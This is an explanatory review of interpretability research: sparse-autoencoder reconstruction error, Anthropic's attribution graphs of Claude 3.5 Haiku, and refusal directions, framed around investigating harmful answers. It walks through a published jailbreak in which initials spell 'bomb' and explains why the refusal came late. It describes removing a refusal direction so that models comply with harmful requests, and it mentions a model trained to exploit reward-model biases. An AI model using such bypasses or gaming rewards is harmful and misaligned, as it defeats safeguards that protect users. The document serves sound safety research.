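loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

By this measure the SAE scored 98.2%. If the normal loss were 2 and setting the layer to zero raised it to 12, a score of 98.2% would mean a loss of 2.18. An investigator could correctly cite either 98% or 10% as the share of GPT-4 that the same SAE preserves. The 98% figure looks good because setting a layer of the residual stream to zero does so much damage that almost any reconstruction is much better. The 10% figure looks bad partly because loss improves slowly with computation, so even a small rise in loss cancels the benefit of a lot of training.

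### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) showed in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that a very simple formula predicts much of the reconstruction error, so the error is not just noise.

They used Gemma 2 2B and 9B (the numbers are billions of parameters) with the Gemma Scope SAEs, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a similar public collection. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and discarded the first 200 tokens or so of each, which SAEs find easier to rebuild. That left about 247,000 activations per layer. They fitted two linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the remaining 97,000:

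‖x − x̂‖² ≈ a · x + constant

x − x̂ ≈ Bx + constants

The first formula predicts the squared length of the error, which the researchers call its norm. The second uses a matrix B to predict the whole error vector. The score, R², is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than guessing the average. Across the SAEs they tested, R² was 0.70 to 0.95 for the norm and 0.15 to 0.72 for the vector.

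Missing features would explain both results. In the Lambeth example, the Lambeth direction is still present in x, so a matrix can predict that part of the error exactly. The norm works similarly. If a missing feature always has strength 3 when active, it adds 9 to the squared error, and a linear formula can produce that 9 by multiplying the feature's strength by 3. When many missing features point in nearly unrelated directions, their contributions can be added together.

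Engels and colleagues tested some simpler explanations. SAE reconstructions are often too short (Gemma Scope's by about 10%), so the matrix might only have been correcting their length. In that case the predicted error would point in the same direction as x, with a cosine similarity close to 1, but the measured similarity was about 0.5. They also tried to predict the error's norm from the token's identity, the activation's length, the number of active features and the model's own loss. Each did much worse than the full activation, except in the first few layers, where the token's identity did better.

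Engels and colleagues summarise their result by saying that about half of the error vector is predictable. Shi and colleagues object to reading this as half of the error's variance. The score is an average R² that weights every coordinate of the vector equally, whatever its variance. If an error has two coordinates with variances of 9 and 1, and the regression explains 20% of the variance in the first and 80% in the second, the average R² is 0.5, but the regression explains only 26% of the total variance.

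At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues predicted a larger SAE's errors on individual tokens well by multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error on each token by one fixed number. Larger SAEs therefore mostly have high error on the same passages as smaller ones. If an SAE poorly reconstructs the tokens just before a harmful answer, an investigator shouldn't count on a larger SAE of the same kind to do much better.

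### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

The second regression also gives a way to divide up the error. The part that B predicts is the linear error, and what remains is the nonlinear error. Adding the linear prediction to the reconstruction gives a second, lower FVU:

FVU_nonlinear = 1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx)

In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, this number hardly changed with dictionary size, as long as the number of active features per token stayed the same. Larger dictionaries reduced only the linear error. The researchers concluded that the features which larger dictionaries pick up must come out of the linear part, and they labelled this shrinking portion absent features. (At some other layers the nonlinear error also fell a little as dictionaries grew.)

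For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active features per token, they fitted

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 W^(−0.317)

where W is the number of features in the dictionary. The nonlinear error was about 0.122 throughout. The table works out what the fit implies at several sizes.

| Dictionary size | Absent features | Other linear error | Nonlinear error | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.311 |
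| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.251 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.004 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.190 |

Halving the values in the absent-features column takes a dictionary about nine times as large. The largest Gemma Scope dictionary has about a million features, so the floor of 0.186 is an extrapolation that assumes the nonlinear error stays constant at sizes nobody has tried. Shi and colleagues stress that a constant in a fitted curve doesn't prove any error is irreducible.

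To explain the three columns, Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is the sum of many features, only a few of them active at once, plus a dense part that has no sparse description. An SAE can then go wrong by lacking a feature, being unable to represent the dense part, or getting the strengths or directions of its own features slightly wrong. The first two would mostly appear as linear error, and the third, which the SAE itself introduces, as nonlinear error. In the earlier example, Lambeth is an absent feature, and the missing 0.2 units of "plural noun" are a mistake of the third kind.

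If this is right, much of the dark matter in the middle layers of Gemma 2 is produced by the sparse autoencoder itself and contains no undiscovered mechanism. That would matter a great deal to someone investigating a harmful answer, so the evidence deserves a close look.

Three tests compared the linear and nonlinear error directly. The first measured how well the activation predicts each part's norm, since a sum of missing features should have a predictable norm. Across 329 SAEs, the norm of the nonlinear error was notably harder to predict. For the second test, the researchers trained a new SAE on each kind of error from one SAE. The one trained on nonlinear error had a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.59, against 0.54 for linear error, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable on an automated test. Both results fit the view that the nonlinear error comes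 from the SAE's own mistakes rather than missing features, but the FVU gap is small. An SAE trained on pure mistakes would ideally find nothing to learn, yet the one trained on nonlinear error still explained about 40% of the variance.

In the third test, they replaced x in the model with the reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear error. Adding either error back repaired the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that error's size. Leaving out the nonlinear error therefore makes the predictions worse, even if the SAE created that error.

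They also tested the method on artificial activations with known answers. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as real activations, hid some of the features, and added random noise either to the activations (to imitate the dense part) or to the new reconstructions (to imitate the SAE's own mistakes). The method's estimate of the dense part had a correlation of 0.98 with the first kind of noise, and its estimate of the SAE's mistakes had a correlation of 0.90 with the second, so the separation was good but not complete. The method didn't work as expected on artificial activations built from random directions. The favourable result therefore depends on how closely real activations resemble an SAE's output.

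Engels and colleagues tried to reduce the nonlinear error by keeping the dictionary but replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of the same number of features. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part barely changed. Poor feature strengths chosen by the encoder therefore can't be the main source of the nonlinear error, although slightly wrong feature directions still could be.

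They had more success with information from elsewhere in the model. SAE reconstructions of the previous layer's residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs each predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error at layer 20. The layer's own reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but the researchers warn that this is partly by definition, because they calculate the nonlinear error from that reconstruction.

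### Variance and behaviour

FVU weights each direction by how much it varies, but a direction that varies little may determine the model's answer. An FVU of 0.22 therefore does not mean that 22% of any behaviour is unexplained. Suppose an activation varies along only two directions. One tracks position in the text and has a variance of 99, and the other determines whether the model says "Sure" or "Sorry" and has a variance of 1. An SAE that reconstructs the first perfectly and misses the second has an FVU of only 0.01, although it has lost everything that determines whether the model refuses.

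Shi and colleagues collect real examples of the mismatch. In one, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) took the directions that represent particular concepts in a model's activations and split off a small component, built from directions to which the model's output is especially sensitive. This component accounted for a median of 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's component put that concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder. The models are proprietary and Shi and colleagues found no replication, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

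SAEs can also devote many features to a direction that has little effect on the model's output. Braun and colleagues (2024) examined the direction with the highest variance at one site in a model and found that changing it after the first token had no effect on the output. An ordinary SAE devoted 593 features to this direction, while an SAE they trained to preserve the model's output used two.

FVU is also an average over ordinary text, and a prompt that produces a harmful answer may be very different from that text. Each FVU value describes only one layer, but a model's answer depends on computation at every layer, and no formula converts each layer's error into a share of the final output.

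The term "dark matter" is also confusing because researchers have used it for three different quantities, which Shi and colleagues tabulate. The first is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). On Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance at a middle layer, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The second is the share of influence that passes through error nodes in an attribution graph, and the third is the share of prompts for which researchers did not find a satisfying explanation. These quantities have different denominators, so it makes no sense to compare them or to use them to call one model "darker" than another.

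### Whether the error affects the output

Investigators can learn more by intervening on the error itself. In the 2024 post *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee replaced activations with SAE reconstructions and compared the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from random changes of the same size. The SAE errors did more damage, which suggested that SAEs systematically lose information the model relies on.

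Heimersheim and Mendel, and later Lee and Heimersheim, questioned the comparison. Engels and colleagues report that the effect disappears if the random change points along the difference between two real activations. A completely random direction may correspond to little that the model represents, whereas the difference between two activations consists of things it does represent. The replies remove the reason for calling SAE errors pathological, but they don't show that the errors are harmless, because a change towards another real activation is the kind that should alter what a model writes.

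Marks and colleagues, whose numbered-list circuit appeared earlier, include reconstruction errors in their circuits. At each site they write the activation as a sum of active features plus the error, and they treat the error as one more node, which they can patch or ablate like a feature. Shi and colleagues report that removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and capped how well any circuit could perform, so a circuit made only of interpretable features would have failed at the task it was supposed to explain. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

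A follow-up experiment on Gemma 2 2B, which its authors called preliminary, looked more closely at one such task. Given "The girls that the assistants hate", the model should continue with a plural verb such as "go" rather than "goes". The experimenters measured faithfulness on a scale that runs from a fully ablated model to the intact one:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms, C is the circuit, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average. If m is 4 for C, 5 for M and 0 for ∅, the faithfulness is 0.8. When the intact model has almost no preference, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can take absurd values. The experimenters therefore kept only prompts with a logit difference above 4, which left 16,433 out of 50,538. With this filter, the average faithfulness of a circuit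 with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

They then left the features unchanged and set the residual-stream errors at the last word to their averages in every layer but the final two. Faithfulness fell to 0.13, so the model had lost most of its preference for the right verb. When they also restored about 25 features in each of layers 18 and 19 to their original values, faithfulness recovered to between 0.75 and 0.85. Much of the effect of the errors in earlier layers therefore came from helping to compute features that the SAEs capture in later layers.

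No single layer's sparse autoencoder error accounted for the drop in faithfulness. Ablating the errors in a few neighbouring layers usually lowered faithfulness modestly, while ablating those in layers 11 to 18 together reduced it to about 0.3. This looks like distributed causation, but backup components could produce the same pattern by compensating for small losses.

One objection to all such experiments is that an SAE reconstruction, like an ablation, may put the model into a state it never reaches on real text. Restoring the error would then help only by making the activation normal again, and we would learn nothing from the experiment about how the model picks its verbs.

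When the experimenters patched the error from a singular sentence into a plural one, the model moved towards the singular verb. This counts against the simplest version of this objection, because the errors must contain information about the sentence. But they would contain it even if there were no undiscovered mechanism. In the earlier example, the SAE rebuilt 4.8 of 5 units of "plural noun", leaving 0.2 units in the error. Patching that error changes how plural the activation is, even though the dictionary already has the relevant feature.

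A better test would ablate the linear and nonlinear errors separately. Missing features would be the more likely explanation if removing the linear part destroyed the model's performance, and the SAE's own mistakes would be more likely if only the nonlinear part mattered. Neither result would settle the question alone, because the split by Engels and colleagues is imperfect.

For a harmful answer, the experiment is most useful when run on the actual prompt. The investigator can give the model the original features with the error from a harmless twin prompt, then the twin's features with the original error. If the model still complies when only the error is swapped, but refuses when only the features are swapped, the features probably contain what produced the answer. If swapping the error alone produces a refusal, a finding that names one feature leaves out a but-for cause.

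### Concepts missing from general dictionaries

SAEs can lack features for things a model knows or does. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. It also cites Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found that SAEs trained on general pretraining text had no features for refusing a request, while SAEs trained on chats did. An investigator who wanted to know why a chat model had failed to refuse could therefore thoroughly search an SAE trained on general text and never find the relevant feature.

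This happens because a feature that is active on one token in a million barely reduces the average error in the training loss, however important it is on that token. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) that shows the effect on artificial data. The activations were sums of 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, and the SAEs also had 3,200 features. Two standard types of SAE explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most common.

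The same researchers also trained SAEs on real activations with the feature directions frozen at random values. On an automated test of how well a short description predicts when a feature is active, these SAEs scored 0.87 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.90. So neither a low FVU nor a set of readable descriptions guarantees that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses.

Training an SAE on a narrower subject can find more of the rare concepts. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B using about 195,000 medical questions and answers, roughly 50 million tokens. They report that these SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's with the same number of active features. Their dictionary had features for infectious mononucleosis and for hair cells in the ear, while the Gemma Scope features they list for comparison included the word "often" and the articles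 "a" and "an". The remaining error was smaller and less of it was linearly predictable, which is consistent with the new SAEs having picked up features that the general ones lacked.

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a medical SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its field requires, but their evidence doesn't support this. A substantial nonlinear error remained, and they had no independent list of the medical concepts in Gemma 2 to check against. In practice, an investigator also has to choose the subject before training the SAE, and may not yet know whether a harmful answer about medicine depended on medical concepts, refusal, or the user's tone.

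For board games, unlike medicine, researchers can independently list the facts a model ought to represent. Karvonen and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues review, tested SAEs on a model that had learned to predict chess moves. The best SAEs scored 0.48 for how well single features identified facts about the board. Linear probes, with a separate one for each fact, scored 0.98 on the same activations. The probes could therefore read most of the information from the activations, but the SAEs had not isolated it.

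Probes do well on language models too. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested them with scarce data, unbalanced data, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. In all four settings, probes that read SAE features did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression. An investigator who suspects a particular concept can therefore probe for it directly, even if no dictionary contains it. The probe shows only that the concept is present in the activation, so the investigator still has to patch the probe's direction to learn whether the concept influenced the answer. Probes also can't find concepts that nobody has thought to look for, as SAEs were supposed to do.

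## How much Anthropic's attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku explain

A sparse autoencoder describes one activation at a time, so even a perfect one would not show the steps a model took from the prompt to its answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that draws these steps as a diagram, called an attribution graph. Separate nodes in the graph represent the part of the computation that the features fail to reproduce. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explained the method and measured its coverage mainly on a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

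### Features, error nodes and frozen attention

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. A transcoder reads the residual stream just before an MLP block and uses features to predict the block's output, so it imitates a step of the computation instead of reconstructing a single activation as an SAE does. In the cross-layer version, a feature that reads from one layer can help predict the output of that layer's MLP block and of every later one. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

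Replacing all the MLP blocks with these features produces a substitute for the original model. Its predictions are imperfect, and small errors in early layers grow in later ones. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add back the exact difference between each real MLP output and the predicted one. They also copy the attention patterns (how much each head attends to each earlier token) from the original model and hold them fixed. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this is true only for that prompt, because the corrections differ for every input.

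The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections (error nodes) and the candidate outputs. The strength of the connection from a feature s to a later node t is

A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

where a(s) is how active the feature is and w(s → t) is the weight between the two on this prompt. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 3 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to that feature's input. When Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues found a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and also a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin.

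Nothing feeds into an error node, so a researcher who traces a path back to one can go no further. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which a user asked Claude, in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software. Claude refused, and features related to refusal were active, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what had triggered the refusal.

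### What each figure is a share of

The two papers report several figures that a reader could take for the proportion of the model that Anthropic understands.

| Reported figure | Model | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying insight for about 25% | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts the researchers tried, by their own rough estimate |
| Substitute's top token matched in 50% of cases | 18-layer model | Next-token predictions that the model got right with under 80% confidence |
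| Reconstruction error of 21.7% | Claude 3.5 Haiku | MLP outputs, averaged over layers |
| Reconstruction error of 11.5% | 18-layer model | MLP outputs, averaged over layers |
| Completeness of 0.80 | 18-layer model, one prompt | Inputs to the graph's nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output |
| Replacement score of 0.61 | 18-layer model, one prompt | Influence on the output, followed back to where it starts |
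| 20% less explained with a tenth of the nodes | Typical graph | The behaviour that the full graph explains |

Completeness and the replacement score both measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. To calculate them, the researchers take the absolute value of every connection and rescale them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. Completeness is the share of these inputs that comes from features or tokens, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes.

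Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 75% of its own input from the tokens and 25% from another error node. Then

replacement = 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60

completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.8) = 0.78

The weights 1 and 0.8 in the second line are the output node's influence on itself and the feature's influence on the output. Completeness counts every well-explained step, whereas the replacement score loses something at each step, so the difference between them grows with path length. When Ameisen and colleagues used transcoders whose features each contribute to a single layer, completeness on the same prompt was almost unchanged at 0.78, but the replacement score fell from 0.61 to 0.37. This is probably because the paths were longer. On another prompt, the average path took 3.7 steps with these transcoders and 2.3 with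 cross-layer transcoders.

Multiplying a quarter of prompts by half of the tokens and 80% completeness does not show that the graphs explain 10% of Claude. The multiplication would be valid only if each fraction were a share of what the previous one selected, and none is. The quarter concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the other two concern the small model. The 50% describes the substitute running without corrections, while completeness describes graphs whose corrections guarantee that the output matches. The fractions are probably not independent either, since researchers are more likely to find a graph satisfying if it has few error nodes.

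The reconstruction errors of 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 11.5% for the 18-layer model can't be used to compare how well the two models are understood, because the transcoders imitate different MLP blocks and use different numbers of features per token (235 and 88 on average). The measure resembles the FVU figures for Gemma 2, but those describe the residual stream. In calculating the 50% score, Ameisen and colleagues left out predictions above 80% confidence because they considered them boring, and including them would probably have raised the score. They also left out everything the model got wrong, so the score has little bearing on failures.

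Absolute values also hide whether a node pushed the output up or down, which matters when looking for a cause. In a hypothetical model, some known features add 4 to the lead of "Sure" over "Sorry" and others subtract 4.5. An error node adds 1.5, so "Sure" leads by 1. The error node supplies only 15% of the total input by absolute value, but without it "Sorry" would lead by 0.5. An explanation could therefore have high completeness and still leave out a but-for cause.

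Completeness also depends on how much of the graph the researchers keep. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so they prune the graph and count whatever they discard as error. For a prompt that has the model complete the acronym of an invented security group, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (their default setting) and 0.58 with 27. They then group similar features by hand and publish a diagram of the few groups they consider interesting. They chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these published diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out dull but necessary parts, such as features for "this is a maths problem".

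Newer figures come mostly from small open models. Anthropic released software for drawing graphs of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which uses a separate software library, reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These scores are higher than those for Anthropic's 18-layer model, but they are weak evidence that the method has improved, because the models, prompts and numbers of active features were different. Some newer work has also changed the definitions. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) counts features as explained only if they belong to a labelled group, so unlabelled features reduce completeness, although they increase it under Anthropic's definition.

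### A jailbreak, step by step

In one case, Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. This case is close to what an incident investigator would face. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses when a user asks directly how to make a bomb. In the jailbreak, the user supplies a phrase whose initials spell "bomb", tells the model to put the letters together and explain how to make one, and demands an immediate answer. The model wrote the word and one sentence of basic information, then began a new sentence with "However" and refused to continue.

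In the graph for the direct request, features for bombs combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. These activate features for dangerous requests, which lead to a refusal. In the jailbreak, this chain starts late.

No feature represented the hidden word as a whole while the model was working it out. Separate paths each picked out one initial and raised the scores of outputs with that letter in the right place. These effects combined only in the output, so the features for harmful requests had nothing to respond to until the model had written "BOMB".

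The chain did not start then either. Features for making a bomb stayed inactive, and the two most relevant harm features reached only about 30% and 10% of the strength they had on the direct request. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the attention heads had failed to connect the bomb with the user's instruction to make something. To test this, they switched on a "make a bomb" feature at that token, at ten times the strength it reached a few words later. Features for harmful requests became active, and the model could refuse at once. Features for the word "bomb" in general had much less effect, raising the probability of a refusal to 6% at most.

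The model next restated the request in its own words. In the graphs, this step came from copying and grammar. The restatement activated the missing features at roughly 80% of their strength on the direct request, but by then the model had begun a sentence, and the probability that it would break off to refuse was about 5%. One word later, about 30% of the sampled continuations still avoided giving details. Once the model had named a first ingredient, it almost always continued to the end of the sentence or clause.

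The graph attributes "However" to features for harmful requests together with features for the start of a new sentence. Lindsey and colleagues tested the new-sentence features by setting them to zero in two ways. With the attention patterns held fixed, as they are in the graph, the model mostly skipped "However" and refused directly. When the attention patterns were allowed to change, the model carried on answering the request. The new-sentence features therefore matter for the refusal through their effect on attention, and the researchers acknowledge that this key mechanism is missing from their graphs. A version of the prompt that discouraged sentence breaks made the jailbreak somewhat more effective, which is consistent with new sentences helping the model to refuse.

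### Whether the jailbreak had one cause

Several things contributed to the harmful sentence. The disguise is a but-for cause, since the model refuses the undisguised request, but it is part of the prompt and doesn't explain what happened inside the model. The best candidate for an internal cause is the model's failure to connect the bomb with the instruction to make one. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a feature set to ten times its usual strength produced a refusal, which doesn't show that it would have done so at its usual strength.

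Grammar and consistency with what the model had already written explain why it continued the sentence, and so how much information the user received. Under the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's definition, these two factors would count as contributing if the answer would probably have been less harmful without them. Chance also played a part, because some sampled continuations avoided the details.

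Which factor an investigator names depends on which outcome they want to explain. The model plausibly began to answer because it had not connected the bomb to the instruction, but that explains little about why it continued after the harm features had become active. Grammar may explain why it continued, though not why it started. A finding that names either factor as "the" cause of the jailbreak would leave out part of what went wrong. It would also rest on an incomplete trace. Attention probably determined whether the model connected the bomb to the instruction, and it helped determine when the refusal began, so the undescribed part of the computation is unlikely to be negligible.

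Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs usually show parallel mechanisms, which sometimes cooperate and sometimes compete. They found another example in a model that other researchers had trained to score well with biased reward models. When a user asked for the best ingredient for a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Features for reward-model biases contributed weakly to this answer, while paths from ordinary recipe features contributed more, apparently because training had also taught the model to mention chocolate in any recipe. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

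The soup experiment resembles a but-for test, but the researchers used negative steering, which pushes features below zero. Ameisen and colleagues explain that they often had to do this because setting features to zero changed the output too little. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism. But negative steering does more than remove a feature's contribution, because it also adds a push in the opposite direction. The experiment therefore shows that the bias features could influence the answer, but it does not show whether the model would still have said "Chocolate" without them.

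### Computation that the error nodes do not cover

The attribution graphs freeze attention patterns, so they show what information a head copies from one token to another but not why the head attended to the token it copied from. Completeness and the replacement score don't measure this omission, because the connection still counts as explained. A graph with no error nodes could still leave out the decisive step.

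Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which their graphs were "essentially useless" because they don't show why the model attends to particular earlier words. In one, the text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", and Claude continues with "Sally". The graph traces this output to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word, presumably because it also followed "Aunt". In another, Claude answers a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended by choosing B, 1945. The graph traces the letter B to features on the correct option but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

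To explain an attention pattern, researchers have to consider features in pairs. A head computes an attention score between two tokens from a query vector q at the current token and a key vector k at the earlier one. If each vector is a sum of feature contributions plus an error, the score is

q · k = (q₁ + q₂ + … + e_q) · (k₁ + k₂ + … + e_k)

If 100 features are active at each token, a single attention head has 10,000 pairs of features for a single pair of tokens. The error e_q also combines with every key-side feature, e_k combines with every query-side feature, and the two errors combine with each other.

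In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (July 2025) introduced a method that explains attention patterns through pairs of features and adds the results to attribution graphs. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the few directions that one part of the model writes into a token and an attention head later reads. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides a head's attention scores among interpretable components and measures how much of each score they leave unexplained. That remainder provides a coverage figure for attention, which the 2025 graphs lacked, but it is a share of an attention score, so its denominator differs from those of the other coverage figures.

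These methods address the kind of gap that Lindsey and colleagues found in the jailbreak, but a failure to refuse is harder to explain because the investigator needs to know why something did not happen. Attribution graphs include only active features, and tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing the prompt with a similar one on which the missing features are active. Lindsey and colleagues narrowed their search this way, using the direct request for comparison. An investigator without a suitable second prompt would have little idea where to look.

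### Published successes and real incidents

Lindsey and colleagues say that their case studies are successes and a biased sample, because they chose prompts on which the method had revealed something interesting. An investigator has to explain whichever prompt led to the incident, even if it is hard to trace. The one-in-four figure is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that an attribution graph will explain an incident.

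The true chance may well be lower. Users who want to get past a model's training often write prompts unlike ordinary text, and Ameisen and colleagues expect a transcoder to do badly on unusual text such as the scrambled request for malware. Long conversations are also a problem, because a graph with separate features for every token grows with the length of the text. (On the other hand, an investigator might spend months on a serious incident, while Lindsey and colleagues usually had an overall picture within one or two hours when the method worked.)

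Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, tried to make long conversations manageable by averaging the activations over each speaker's turn and training an SAE on the averages. On Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model, the SAE's squared error was 9.7% of the squared size of these averages. Its error on individual tokens was 180%, which is worse than always predicting zero. The method can identify the subject or tone of a whole turn, but it is not designed to find the kind of detail the jailbreak depended on, such as the word at which a refusal should have begun.

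Researchers could also reword the harmful prompt until its graph becomes readable, but the new prompt may work differently inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues replaced one word in the jailbreak phrase with another that started with the same letter, so the initials still spelled the same word. A person would have considered the two prompts equivalent, but with the new one the model refused with high probability partway through its first sentence.

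Failing to find a mechanism is weak evidence that it is absent. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features. They also warn that a safety audit that finds no problem should change an auditor's mind only modestly. For example, if an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a dangerous mechanism exists, and a 25% chance that a graph would reveal it if it did, a graph that reveals nothing lowers the probability only to 43%.

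### The edge-case objection

Hendrycks and Hiscott think unusual prompts would be hard to explain even with better tools. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that researchers want an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, perhaps a paragraph, of a model whose weights take up terabytes. If a paragraph were enough, the model could presumably have been far smaller. A summary can keep the general patterns, but it loses the edge cases that no simple rule covers. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle those cases, and risks often arise in them.

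They support this with a 2023 study of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers spent months identifying components involved in one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The rewording of the jailbreak phrase is a similar case. If incidents are edge cases almost by definition, a mechanism found on typical prompts may be the wrong one for explaining one.

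Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer an account of explanation that suggests a reply. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that an explanation predict the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation has the second property, over some set of inputs D, to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer match the model's own:

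sᵢ ≈ xᵢ for every layer i and every input in D

Here sᵢ is the predicted activation and xᵢ the real one. Faithfulness is a matter of degree and is always relative to a stated D. An investigator can explain an edge case by letting D be the harmful prompt and a handful of close variants. This doesn't require compressing terabytes into a paragraph, because most of what the model can do has no bearing on those few prompts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the precision an explanation needs depends on its purpose. A rough explanation may be enough to steer a model, but guaranteeing that a critical system is safe may require a very precise one.

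The reply answers the argument about size, but the objection still applies to attribution graphs. Taken literally, the formula gives a corrected graph a perfect score on its own prompt, since the error nodes force every activation to match. A graph made almost entirely of error nodes would also score perfectly. The formula is useful only together with another of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirements, that a mechanistic explanation give a causal chain with no unexplained gaps. Error nodes and frozen attention patterns are such gaps. Choosing a narrow D doesn't close these gaps, because the features still come from a transcoder trained on a broad range of text, and they captured very little on the scrambled request for malware.

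Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend that researchers start instead from patterns of activity across many neurons, and report using such patterns to make models more honest and harder to attack. This approach does not trace every step. An investigator using it would ask whether some broad pattern, such as one for refusal, was too weak, rather than which chain of features produced a harmful answer.

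## Harmful answers and refusals: one direction or many small effects

The best-known pattern of this kind is the refusal direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction in activation space that controlled refusal. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests too. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

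By the tests of necessity and sufficiency, this direction is about as close to a single cause as interpretability research has come. Arditi and colleagues were more cautious than their title, calling the work an "existence proof" and saying that the meaning of the directions was unclear, since they might represent harm or danger rather than refusal. Removing the direction also worked much less well in some settings. With the direction removed, Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 63% of test requests when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). With its default system prompt, it did so for only 4%, so something other than the direction was apparently enough to keep it from complying.

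### Several directions that control refusal

Arditi and colleagues found their directions by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless requests. At any one place in the model, that comparison can yield only one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead used optimisation to search for any direction with the same effects, and found whole families of them:

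r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

Each direction r is a weighted sum of directions b that are at right angles to one another, and none of the weights λ is negative. Nearly every such r controls refusal. The researchers call this family of directions a cone. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although directions from the larger cones controlled refusal less reliably.

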